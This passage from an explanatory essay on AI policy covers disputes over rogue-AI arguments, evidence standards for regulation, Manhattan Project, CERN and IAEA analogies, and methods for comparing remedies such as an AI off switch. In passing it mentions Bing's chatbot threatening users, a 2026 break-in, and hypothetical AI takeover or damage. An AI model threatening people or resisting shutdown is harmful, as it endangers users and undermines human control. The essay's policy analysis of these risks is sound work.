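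A commenter called S.K. answered the essay point by point. S.K. summarizes the book's chapters as a short list of claims without any parables, which suggests that the argument doesn't need the stories. S.K. calls Yudkowsky's love of metaphors an "unfortunate quirk" that harms how people see his arguments but not their relevance. S.K. responds to the complaint about missing evidence by saying that no known AI could survive without people or take over from them, so it would gain nothing by trying. Readers of Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum similarly argued that some dangers would appear only in very capable systems, so the case for expecting them has to rest partly on logic.

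An example with invented numbers shows how much a theory like this can learn from present systems. Suppose a person gives it a 20% chance of being true. If it is true, there is a 95% chance that today's weaker systems will get through the year without serious misbehavior, and if it is false, the chance is 99%. After a quiet year, the probability that the theory is true is

(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.99) ≈ 0.19

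so good behavior hardly counts against it. After a year with serious misbehavior, the probability would be

(0.20 × 0.05) / (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.01) ≈ 0.56

Many years without serious misbehavior therefore don't necessarily refute a testable theory. But the theory is testable only if its supporters state in advance what counts as serious misbehavior and how likely it is. If they don't, they can explain whatever happens, and Barnett and colleagues have a good point. The July 2026 break-in doesn't settle the dispute. It was serious, but people survived it and can learn from it, as Barnett and colleagues would expect.

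The three critics have a commercial interest in the outcome. They founded Mechanize, which sells leading AI companies simulated workplaces where AI models practice tasks such as fixing software. At its launch, the company said its aim was "the full automation of the economy". The halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want could put it out of business. This is a reason to check the critics' claims carefully, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares also have a stake, because their reputations depend on the opposite conclusion.

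### Waiting for evidence

The only precedents for something that has never happened may be fictional. A rule that governments should act only on dangers already observed would therefore exclude much the same dangers as a rule against acting on anything that sounds like a film. Governor Newsom used the first rule, the more respectable of the two, in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, and said that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science".

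Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks, because evidence accumulates faster for some risks than for others. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers also study what they can measure in a laboratory, which leaves out many effects on society. And there is no data from a new kind of disaster until it happens.

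The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Casper and colleagues think that its record made engineers neglect safety warnings. Nine successes are weaker evidence than they seem. If every launch had a 28% chance of disaster, the chance of nine successes in a row would still be

0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05

or about one in 20. The record alone could not rule out a risk that no astronaut would accept.

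Casper and colleagues also point to the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. In each, industries that stood to lose from regulation insisted there wasn't enough evidence to act. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Casper and colleagues suspect a similar conflict of interest in AI policy, where five of the 17 people who wrote a well-known call for evidence-based rules had company ties that the article didn't list.

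The ozone layer is a better parallel than tobacco for a danger that nobody has observed. Chemists predicted in 1974 that gases used in spray cans would damage the ozone layer, and the United States banned most of those sprays in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. Tobacco is a poor parallel because the doctor was ignoring evidence that already existed. The US Surgeon General had reported in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer.

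But all four warnings turned out to be right, and a fair sample would include false alarms. In 1976, for example, the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and several hundred of them developed a paralyzing illness. The historical cases show that waiting can be a serious mistake, but not how often.

Casper and colleagues' own proposal partly avoids this problem. They distinguish *substantive regulation*, which limits what developers may do, from *process regulation*, which limits how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Weak evidence can be a good reason to delay a ban, but it is also a reason to require labels now, because labels produce evidence and cost much less if the danger turns out to be imaginary.

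Casper and colleagues list 15 measures for AI, including registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. One would require developers to document whether they have a procedure for shutting their systems down, a much less dramatic version of the kill switch. A legislator who thinks rogue AI belongs in films could still support these measures as a way to find out whether the risk is real. They are probably too confident that the costs would be light, since 15 sets of documents are a burden even for a large company. Casper and colleagues answer that the leading developers have already promised to do some of the most demanding work, such as risk assessments.

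Casper and colleagues also draw on film. They open with a line from *Don't Look Up*, in which a US president learns that a comet is about to hit the Earth and decides to "sit tight and assess". Fiction can make waiting for more evidence look as foolish as worrying too early.

### A Manhattan Project, a CERN or an IAEA for AI

Several prominent proposals borrow the name of a real institution. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made 32 recommendations. The top one, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk, was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or surpasses people at every kind of thinking. Axios (2025), to which two commissioners explained the idea the following February, noted that both parties wanted to outcompete China while Congress and the Trump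 administration had little interest in regulating AI. The rivalry with China explains the attention the proposal received at least as well as its famous name does.

Standards of evidence varied on this side too. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, supported a crash program to build a technology that did not yet exist. But Casper and colleagues quote him dismissing rules against AI discrimination because there hadn't been "massive evidence" of a problem.

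A year after the commission's report, President Trump started the Genesis Mission by executive order. The White House (2025) called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". According to the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, the program will connect supercomputers, laboratories, AI systems and data for scientific research. It isn't a race to build general intelligence, so the Manhattan Project comparison had now been applied to two different proposals. Scientific American's *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data* compared the same program to the Moon landings instead.

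IFP, a think tank, points out that the Manhattan Project had one goal and Genesis has 26. GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026) reports that NASA and the health and defense departments have joined the program. The comparison with the Manhattan Project evidently didn't guarantee a comparable budget, since AIP, which covers science policy, reported criticism that the administration was meanwhile seeking a 7% cut to the Energy Department's Office of Science.

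European governments have jointly run CERN, a particle physics laboratory near Geneva, since 1954. Gary Marcus called for a CERN for AI in 2017, and CLAIRE, a network of European researchers, took up the idea the next year. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, applied the label to a €20 billion plan for "gigafactories", large computing centers that governments and companies would fund together. That November the Commission launched RAISE, a €107 million pilot that pools computing power, data and researchers for AI in science. Neither is much like CERN, a single organization that does basic research and has no commercial customers.

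The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material into weapons. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need something similar for superintelligence, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the idea a month later. In 2025 the UN instead created a panel of 40 scientists and a regular dialogue between governments, neither of which can inspect data centers.

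#### What the comparisons bring in and leave out

Matthijs Maas surveys 55 analogies for AI in Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*. He thinks an analogy can't be simply wrong, but it can hide other possible comparisons, miss an important feature of the technology or suggest one that doesn't exist. Comparing AI to nuclear weapons, for example, draws attention to races between countries, while calling it a shared global good draws attention to who benefits. Comparing a proposed organization to an existing one can also affect whether people think it is feasible. The same questions can be put to all three institutions:

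| Model | What it brings in | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | An enemy to beat, secrecy, a single goal and government control | Private companies already lead, and a rival can respond by racing harder |
| CERN | Shared equipment, published results and no military work | Companies compete to sell AI, and some published results could help criminals |
| IAEA | Inspectors and a material they can count | People can copy software, and nobody has an agreed measure of how dangerous a model is |

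Maas mainly collects arguments and examples, so his review can't show how much analogies matter. But he does cite one experiment on how metaphors affect the choice of remedy. In 2011 researchers described crime to some people as a "beast" and to others as a "virus". The first group recommended tougher policing more often, and the second gave more weight to policies like those in public health, though a majority of both groups still preferred policing. Other researchers found no effect in a 2014 follow-up, but the original researchers then found it again with revised questions. A metaphor may therefore shift people's choice between remedies, but probably not by much.

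His review also mentions a closer precedent for a government AI program than the Manhattan Project. From 1983 to 1993, the US Defense Department's research agency spent $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which aimed at "machines that think" but didn't produce them. Nobody campaigns to repeat it, partly because it failed and partly because few people have heard of it. People who choose a historical model for its fame and success will tend to expect too much from a program that copies it.

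### Familiar images and different audiences

These cases suggest that any familiar image, from film or history, may help a proposal get attention. The two sources overlap, since many people know the Manhattan Project mainly from the 2023 film *Oppenheimer*. But a historical model, unlike a fictional one, shows that something similar once worked and gives officials a treaty or an organization chart to copy. So these proposals may also be famous because they seem practical.

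Resemblance to science fiction may help a proposal with people who would otherwise ignore it, but hurt it with people who would have listened anyway. Suppose a plain description reaches 10% of the public, and 60% of those people approve. A description that recalls a film reaches 30%, but it sounds far-fetched, so only 40% of them approve. The second description still wins approval from more of the public, 12% compared with 6%. A legislative committee has to read the proposal in either case, so the resemblance adds no readers there and could lower approval.

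| Audience | Description | Hear of it | Approve, among those who hear | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Plain | 10% | 60% | 6% | 4% |
| Public | Like a film | 30% | 40% | 12% | 18% |
| Committee | Plain | 100% | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Committee | Like a film | 100% | 40% | 40% | 60% |

Among the public, the film-like description doubles the number of supporters but more than quadruples the number of opponents. A campaign group that needs volunteers might accept that trade-off. In the committee, the same description adds no supporters and causes the proposal to lose the vote.

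The numbers are invented, and the drop in approval may be too large, since the name "killer robots" didn't change support for a ban in Carpenter's surveys. Maas reports that vivid accounts of injuries, which had helped campaigns against landmines and blinding lasers, did less for the campaign against autonomous weapons.

Researchers could test these explanations by describing one proposal, such as a government AI laboratory, in four ways. One description would be plain, one would recall a film, and one would mention the Manhattan Project. The fourth would mention a successful but little-known program from the same war that developed the proximity fuze, which detonates a shell near its target. People would first choose which of several proposals to read about, then say whether they support the one they were assigned.

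| If this explanation is right | The researchers should find |
|---|---|
| Only science fiction attracts attention | More people choose the film version than any other |
| Any familiar image attracts attention | The film and Manhattan Project versions both do well, and the fuze version doesn't |
| People want a real precedent | The Manhattan Project and fuze versions both do well, and the film version doesn't |
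| Science fiction discredits a proposal | The film version loses support, whoever chooses to read it |

A test of whether the resemblance helps would need to measure the public, legislators' staff and AI researchers separately, because an average over all three could hide a gain in one group and a loss in another. It would also help to know what AI already reminds people of, since someone who compares it to a film villain may react differently from someone who compares it to a calculator. *From tools to thieves* (2025) offers a way to find out, by asking people for their own metaphors instead of giving them a list.

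Outside experiments, researchers could read the records of debates on AI bills and note who brings up films. In the kill switch debate, it was mostly journalists and opponents. If that is typical, most mentions of *The Terminator* will be jokes against the proposal, so counting them would be a poor way to measure the film's appeal.

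## How can an AI policy proposal be compared with its alternatives?

A legislator considering an off switch for AI can ask how much harm it would prevent, what it would cost, and whether another remedy would do better. She doesn't have to decide whether its resemblance to a film counts for or against it. Government analysts have a standard procedure for such questions, but it is hard to apply to AI because hardly anyone has data on how well the remedies work.

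### The steps of policy analysis

*Bardach's Eightfold Path* lists the eight steps that the policy scholar Eugene Bardach teaches for comparing proposals: define the problem, assemble evidence, construct alternatives, select criteria, project the outcomes, confront the trade-offs, decide, and tell the story. A proposal that is famous because of a vivid image starts with the story, which is Bardach's last step.

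The analyst should describe the problem without mentioning a remedy. For example, the analyst should write "Operators may be unable to stop an AI system before it does serious harm" rather than "AI systems lack an off switch", because the first wording allows for a switch, better testing, backup systems or a slower release.

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to comparing policies, tells officials to weigh the costs, benefits and risks of different ways to reach an objective. But HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) reports that officials typically answer the question "what is the best way to undertake this project?" without asking whether a different project would help the area more. An analyst who starts this way can do everything else correctly and still miss a better remedy.

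*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) sorts AI laws by the harm they address, the considerations that should shape the intervention, and the person or company they target. Changing the target is an easy way to find alternatives. If criminals use AI to imitate people's voices and trick their relatives into sending money, a law could require AI companies to block voice copying without consent, phone companies to flag suspicious calls, or banks to hold large payments to new accounts for a day. The bank rule doesn't depend on whether AI was used, so it would also stop criminals who imitate voices without it.

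The list should also include present policy, with a forecast of what would happen under it. The analyst should then choose criteria, preferably before seeing any estimates, as Paul Nitze did for missile defense. The criteria might include the harm prevented, the cost, who pays, the effect on people's rights, and how easily a later government could reverse the decision. Under HM Treasury's 2022 edition of *The Green Book*, officials made a long list of options, cut it to a short list, and made detailed calculations only for the options that remained. The calculations included a *sensitivity analysis*, which checks whether the ranking changes when the assumptions do.

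### Look for the easier thing

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for early work on digital money, suggests a quick test for futuristic proposals, which is to look for an easier way to get much of the value and ask why nobody has pursued it. One of his examples is seasteading, or founding new communities on artificial structures in the ocean. If many people wanted to live at sea, they could already do so on cruise ships, and oil companies could house the families of their platform workers offshore.

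A reader replied that one ship with permanent residents does exist. The reader also compared the test to a joke in which an economist ignores a $20 bill on the sidewalk because, if it were real, somebody would have picked it up. The comparison is fair, because people may have overlooked an easier remedy or found no way to profit from it.

The test works better for finding alternatives than for rejecting proposals. An easier alternative to a new emergency power over AI might be an annual drill in which each company shuts down a copy of its system and reports how long this took. The drill wouldn't give the government any authority in a crisis, but it would show whether companies can already stop their systems, which legislators would want to know before writing a bigger law. For people who lose their jobs to machines, wage insurance may be an easier alternative to a basic income.

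Szabo also recommends looking for cheap experiments that could show early whether an idea works. He was less successful at judging technologies. He listed artificial intelligence, along with mind uploading, among ideas that were conveniently impossible to disprove, but AI has since become an ordinary product. A test that helps people choose between remedies can still poorly predict which machines engineers will build.

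In *Prioritizing Concrete Proposals*, Hanson prefers proposals with few unmet preconditions and a clear path from adoption to the desired result. A treaty to limit AI, for example, might require rival governments to agree, inspectors to get into data centers, and somebody to punish cheating. A proposal to pay for safety research requires little more than a budget. But the treaty might prevent far more harm if it came about, so having fewer preconditions doesn't make the research proposal better. Hanson admits he hasn't thought very carefully about how good these standards are.

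Hanson applied them to 16 scenarios about *cultural drift*, his term for changes in a culture that gradually make it less able to survive. He could imagine governments soon paying parents to have children, but he couldn't see how a larger population would fix the other kinds of drift. His favorite scenario was one he calls Sacred Goal Futarchy, which respondents to his polls had rated the least likely of the 16. Futarchy, which Hanson invented, is a form of government in which people vote on goals and betting markets choose the policies. No country has tried it, so the scenario seems to have a large unmet precondition.

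Hanson may be right about futarchy, and he explains why he thinks it would work. But his test leaves so much to judgment that it is unlikely to turn anyone against a proposal they already like. The test would be more convincing if people who favor different proposals applied it to the same list of proposals.

### A worked comparison

Suppose that AI accidents will cause an expected 100 units of harm over the next five years under present policy. A unit could be $1 billion, as long as the analyst measures costs in the same way. Remedy A, perhaps an off switch, would cut the harm by 30% if it works, but it has only a 0.3 chance of working and costs 2 units. Remedy B, perhaps a duty to report incidents, would cut the harm by 15%, has a 0.7 chance of working and costs 4. All these numbers are invented. The net benefit of a remedy is

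chance of working × harm prevented if it works − cost

so the two remedies score

A: 0.3 × 30 − 2 = 7

B: 0.7 × 15 − 4 = 6.5

Present policy has a net benefit of zero, and A's is slightly higher than B's. If A's chance of working is 0.2 instead of 0.3, its net benefit falls to 4 and B ranks first. The two are equal when A's chance is about 0.28, and nobody can tell 0.28 from 0.3 for a law that no country has tried. An analyst who has seen a switch prevent a disaster in a film could rank the wrong remedy first by overestimating the switch's chance of working only slightly.

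The government could also adopt both. If the remedies work independently, and each removes its share of whatever harm the other leaves, A leaves 91% of the harm on average and B leaves 89.5% of that. The net benefit of adopting both is

100 × (1 − 0.91 × 0.895) − 6 ≈ 12.6

This is much better than either remedy alone, so an analyst who looks for a single winner can miss the best choice.

| Assumption | A | B | Both | Best choice |
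|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 7 | 6.5 | 12.6 | Both |
| A has a 0.2 chance of working | 4 | 6.5 | 9.9 | Both |
| B adds nothing if A works | 7 | 6.5 | 10.4 | Both |
| Expected harm is 200 | 16 | 17 | 31.1 | Both |
| Expected harm is 20 | −0.2 | −1.9 | −2.3 | Present policy |

The choice between A and B is sensitive to these changes, but adopting both remains justified under most of them. It is not justified when the expected harm is so small that neither remedy is worth its cost. If the harm doubles, B becomes the better single remedy, because it prevents slightly more harm on average and its higher cost matters less.

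Dividing benefits by costs would make A look far better than B, since A returns 4.5 units for each unit spent and B returns only 2.6. But the government would gain almost as much from B, and would gain more by doing both. Partly for reasons like this, HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) says that the department doesn't endorse arbitrary thresholds for this ratio or simply use it to rank projects with different objectives.

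### Comparing the texts of AI laws

For most AI proposals, nobody has reliable numbers to put into such a calculation, but legislators do have the text of each bill. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler et al., 2026) describes software that compares these texts. It scores how strongly a document emphasizes each of five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, competition, and industrial policy. The goals divide into 31 more specific topics, such as testing requirements and whistleblower protection.

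The software cuts a document into overlapping passages of 200 words. A language model turns each passage and each topic description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each topic, the software finds the passage that matches most closely. It then combines the results using weights that the researchers chose. For example, testing counts for 25% of the safety score and whistleblowers for 10%.

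Carvão and colleagues developed the software with 91 laws and other policy documents, each of which they had filed under one of the five goals. In the software's scoring, 73 of the documents (about 80%) scored highest on the goal they were filed under, but this isn't an independent test because they had used the same documents to design the scoring. The software also has trouble separating safety from national security. The 20 documents filed under safety averaged 53.3 for safety and 54.7 for national security, mainly because both subjects involve protection against hackers.

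The researchers then ran the software on 883 other documents. It sorted them much as two commercial AI models did, except that the three often disagreed about safety and national security. Commercial models can also score a single law very differently from the new software. Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave the EU's Digital Markets Act, which restrains large online platforms, 100 for competition and 2.5 for industrial policy, while the new software gave it about 50 and 39. Carvão and colleagues claim only that their scores follow the list of topics more closely, not that they are superior.

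The software could help an analyst find alternatives by searching more than a thousand bills for those on the same subject. Its scores don't measure whether a law would work, so it can't give the chance that remedy A or B would succeed. The scores don't even show whether a provision promotes or restricts something, so a bill that protects whistleblowers and a bill that abolishes their protection could score alike.

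### Searching through combinations

In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) tried to compare the effects of measures against three harms that AI could cause through the media. Members of the public had suggested 31 measures against one of these harms, political manipulation. A government could adopt any combination of them, so there are more than 2 billion possible packages.

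The researchers had a computer search for good packages by repeatedly mixing and altering the best ones it had found. An AI model rewrote short stories about each harm as if a package were in force, then rated how severe and widespread the harm still was. The researchers estimated the cost of each measure themselves, and members of the public rated how much they wanted it. The results depended heavily on how much weight each of these factors got:

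| What the search took into account | Average number of measures | Fall in severity, on a five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Harm only | 11 | 1.76 |
| Harm and public support | 7 | 1.73 |
| Harm and cost | 3 | 1.67 |
| All three, with harm counting most | 5 | 1.58 |
| All three equally | 1 | 1.28 |

Three measures achieved 95% of the reduction that eleven did, which supports Szabo's advice. When the search did not account for cost, it often selected measures that the researchers considered unworkable, such as making it illegal to misrepresent facts with AI.

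These reductions exist only in stories. The AI model imitated human ratings, and the raters in the dataset used to develop it barely agreed with one another, scoring 0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. In a separate test, the model matched people's average severity ratings fairly well, with a correlation of 0.79, but people's impressions of a story can't show whether a law would work. The formula also adds up the costs of the measures but averages their popularity, so it favors packages with fewer measures when cost is included. The researchers offer the method, which costs $60 to $180 per search, as a way to choose policies for closer study.

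### Asking experts to rate many measures

Experts can give opinions about remedies that nobody has tried. In 2023 Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 experts what companies developing human-level AI should do, and 51 replied. On average, they agreed with each of the 50 suggested practices, and nearly everyone supported outside audits. The survey was useful evidence of agreement, but a company with time for only five of the practices couldn't learn from it which five to choose.

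*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a clearer ranking from 24 US experts. The study used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The experts rated 11 kinds of legal and policy measures for desirability and feasibility. They gave their highest ratings to voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks, and their lowest to mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on particular actors.

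The results on audits seem to conflict because the questions were different. A person can think that every company should hire an outside auditor and still doubt that Congress would pass a good law requiring it. The RAND experts thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years, and by the last round they had become more skeptical about the feasibility of most measures. A legislator shouldn't treat such a ranking as evidence that mandatory audits would do little good. The forecast can also be self-fulfilling if legislators reject a measure because experts expect them to.

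The choice of experts may matter as well. Renaissance Numérique (2025), a French think tank, surveyed 44 civil society organizations about ten ways of governing AI. One of the most widely supported was a set of legally binding "red lines" that AI developers must not cross, a much stricter approach than voluntary standards. But the organizations were ranking the approaches by urgency, so some of the difference from the RAND results could again come from the question asked.

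*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a larger Delphi study, in which 272 experts considered 24 risks. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts compared business as usual with a future in which governments and companies make "pragmatic, cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. They thought these efforts would help, but still put the chance of catastrophic harm above 10% for five of the risks and above 5% for all 24.

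If the 24 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least

1 − 0.9⁵ × 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 0.78

The experts may really be that pessimistic, but the risks also overlap, since one disaster could involve both dangerous capabilities and a cyberattack. People also tend to give round numbers when they estimate small chances. The study compared present policy with one broad package, so it can't show which efforts in the package matter most.

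The most useful surveys estimate how much a particular remedy would change a particular risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports estimates by 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters of the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached certain abilities. With safeguards on the models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, the estimate fell back to 0.4%. An analyst could use a reduction like this in the formula for net benefit, although nobody can yet check whether the experts are right.

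### Invented futures

Scenario exercises use fiction deliberately. Participants receive a description of a possible future and work out what could lead to it, or what governments should do about it. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, ran one with the Future of Life Institute. The organizers described four possible states of the world in 2030, and experts identified developments that would make each more likely. Teams then considered policies that might affect those developments and estimated probabilities for them. Only about 20 people took part, and five or six answered each question, so one person changing their mind could noticeably affect the result.

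In a *tabletop exercise*, people play officials or executives in an invented crisis. RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit* draws on five such exercises, interviews, and earlier research to identify what businesses and civil society could do about AI risks without new laws. Tabletop exercises are a good way to find alternatives because players who discover that the government can't act in time have to look for somebody who can. But a measure may succeed in an exercise only because of how the organizers wrote the crisis.

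The scenarios a group discusses can also decide which remedy it chooses. A group that discusses only one future will tend to choose the remedy that suits it. Organizers can reduce this problem by including some dull futures and by asking people outside the exercise how likely each future is. Participants are badly placed to judge this because detail makes a scenario feel more probable than it is.

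#### Experiments set in the future

*The science fiction science method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) proposes turning the thought experiments of science fiction into real experiments. Researchers randomly assign people to controlled versions of a future that differ in one feature, then measure what people think and do in each. Unlike a novel, such an experiment can show whether that feature changed people's responses.

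Rahwan and colleagues compared policies for driverless cars before such cars were in wide use. They asked people what a car should do if it can't avoid a crash and can't save everyone. People wanted cars to save as many lives as possible when they answered as citizens, but wanted cars that protect the passengers when they answered as customers. The researchers also described different regulations and measured whether people would support the government that imposed them or buy a car that followed them. An analyst who assumed that everyone would buy the new cars would miss that a rule that saves the most lives in each crash could lead to more deaths overall if people keep driving older, more dangerous cars because of it.

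Participants in these experiments may not predict their own reactions well, and those who read only a short description may fill the gaps with science fiction they know. Their answers would then reflect that fiction as well as the policy. Researchers can supply more detail with mock apps, virtual reality or a robot controlled by a hidden person. But this detail comes from the researchers' own idea of the future, and participants may guess which answers the researchers want.

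Better simulation can't fix a wrong forecast of the technology or of society. Twenty years ago, researchers asked people how they felt about using nanotechnology to improve the mind, but nanotechnology then developed in other directions. The COVID-19 pandemic made people more willing to accept care robots, which researchers who had studied those robots earlier could hardly have anticipated.

Rahwan and colleagues therefore advise studying technologies that already exist as small prototypes and whose effects appear quickly and don't transform everything. For AI, they recommend narrow uses such as medical triage. The method thus suits laws on companion chatbots better than proposals about superintelligence, where a comparison with dull alternatives would be most useful. They also warn that officials may fixate on numbers that look precise but are very uncertain.

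Researchers could still test whether people would use an off switch, a remedy familiar from films. The switch helps only if somebody presses it, and Rahwan and colleagues cite research in which people obeyed a robot boss. An experimenter could put volunteers in charge of a simulated power station run by an AI, giving some a stop button and requiring others to approve each major action in advance. When the AI started doing damage, the experimenter could measure how much of it each group prevented.

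### The cost of delay

Comparing remedies takes time. The experts in the RAND study gave their answers in January and February 2025, and RAND published the results in March 2026. But an official may have 48 hours to make a recommendation and 15 minutes to read about it, according to *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy*. It describes a competition in which entrants used forecasts about five AI scenarios to write policy advice on a four-page template.

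Waiting is risky because of what policy scholars call the *Collingridge dilemma*. A technology is easiest to steer when it is new, but nobody knows its effects yet. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on it, and changing it is expensive.

The example of remedies A and B shows how long a delay can be worthwhile. Suppose the government can afford only one of them. If it chooses now, it picks A for an expected net benefit of 7. A perfect trial could instead reveal whether A works. If it does, the government adopts A and gains 28, and if it doesn't, the government adopts B and gains 6.5. Before the trial, the average is

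0.3 × 28 + 0.7 × 6.5 ≈ 13

so the information is worth about 6 units. But harm continues while the trial runs. If the harm comes evenly over the five years and a delay doesn't make the remedies cheaper, the trial stops being worthwhile after about 22 months. If nearly all the harm would come in the first year, even a six-month trial would take too long.

A government that can afford both remedies could require incident reports without waiting for a complete answer, and use them to find out whether an off switch would have helped. Remedies that are cheap and easy to reverse need less study than ones that create lasting powers. HM Treasury likewise plans to tell British officials how much detail is proportionate for projects of different cost and complexity. For A and B, a few minutes of arithmetic would show that A's chance of working is the number to investigate first.
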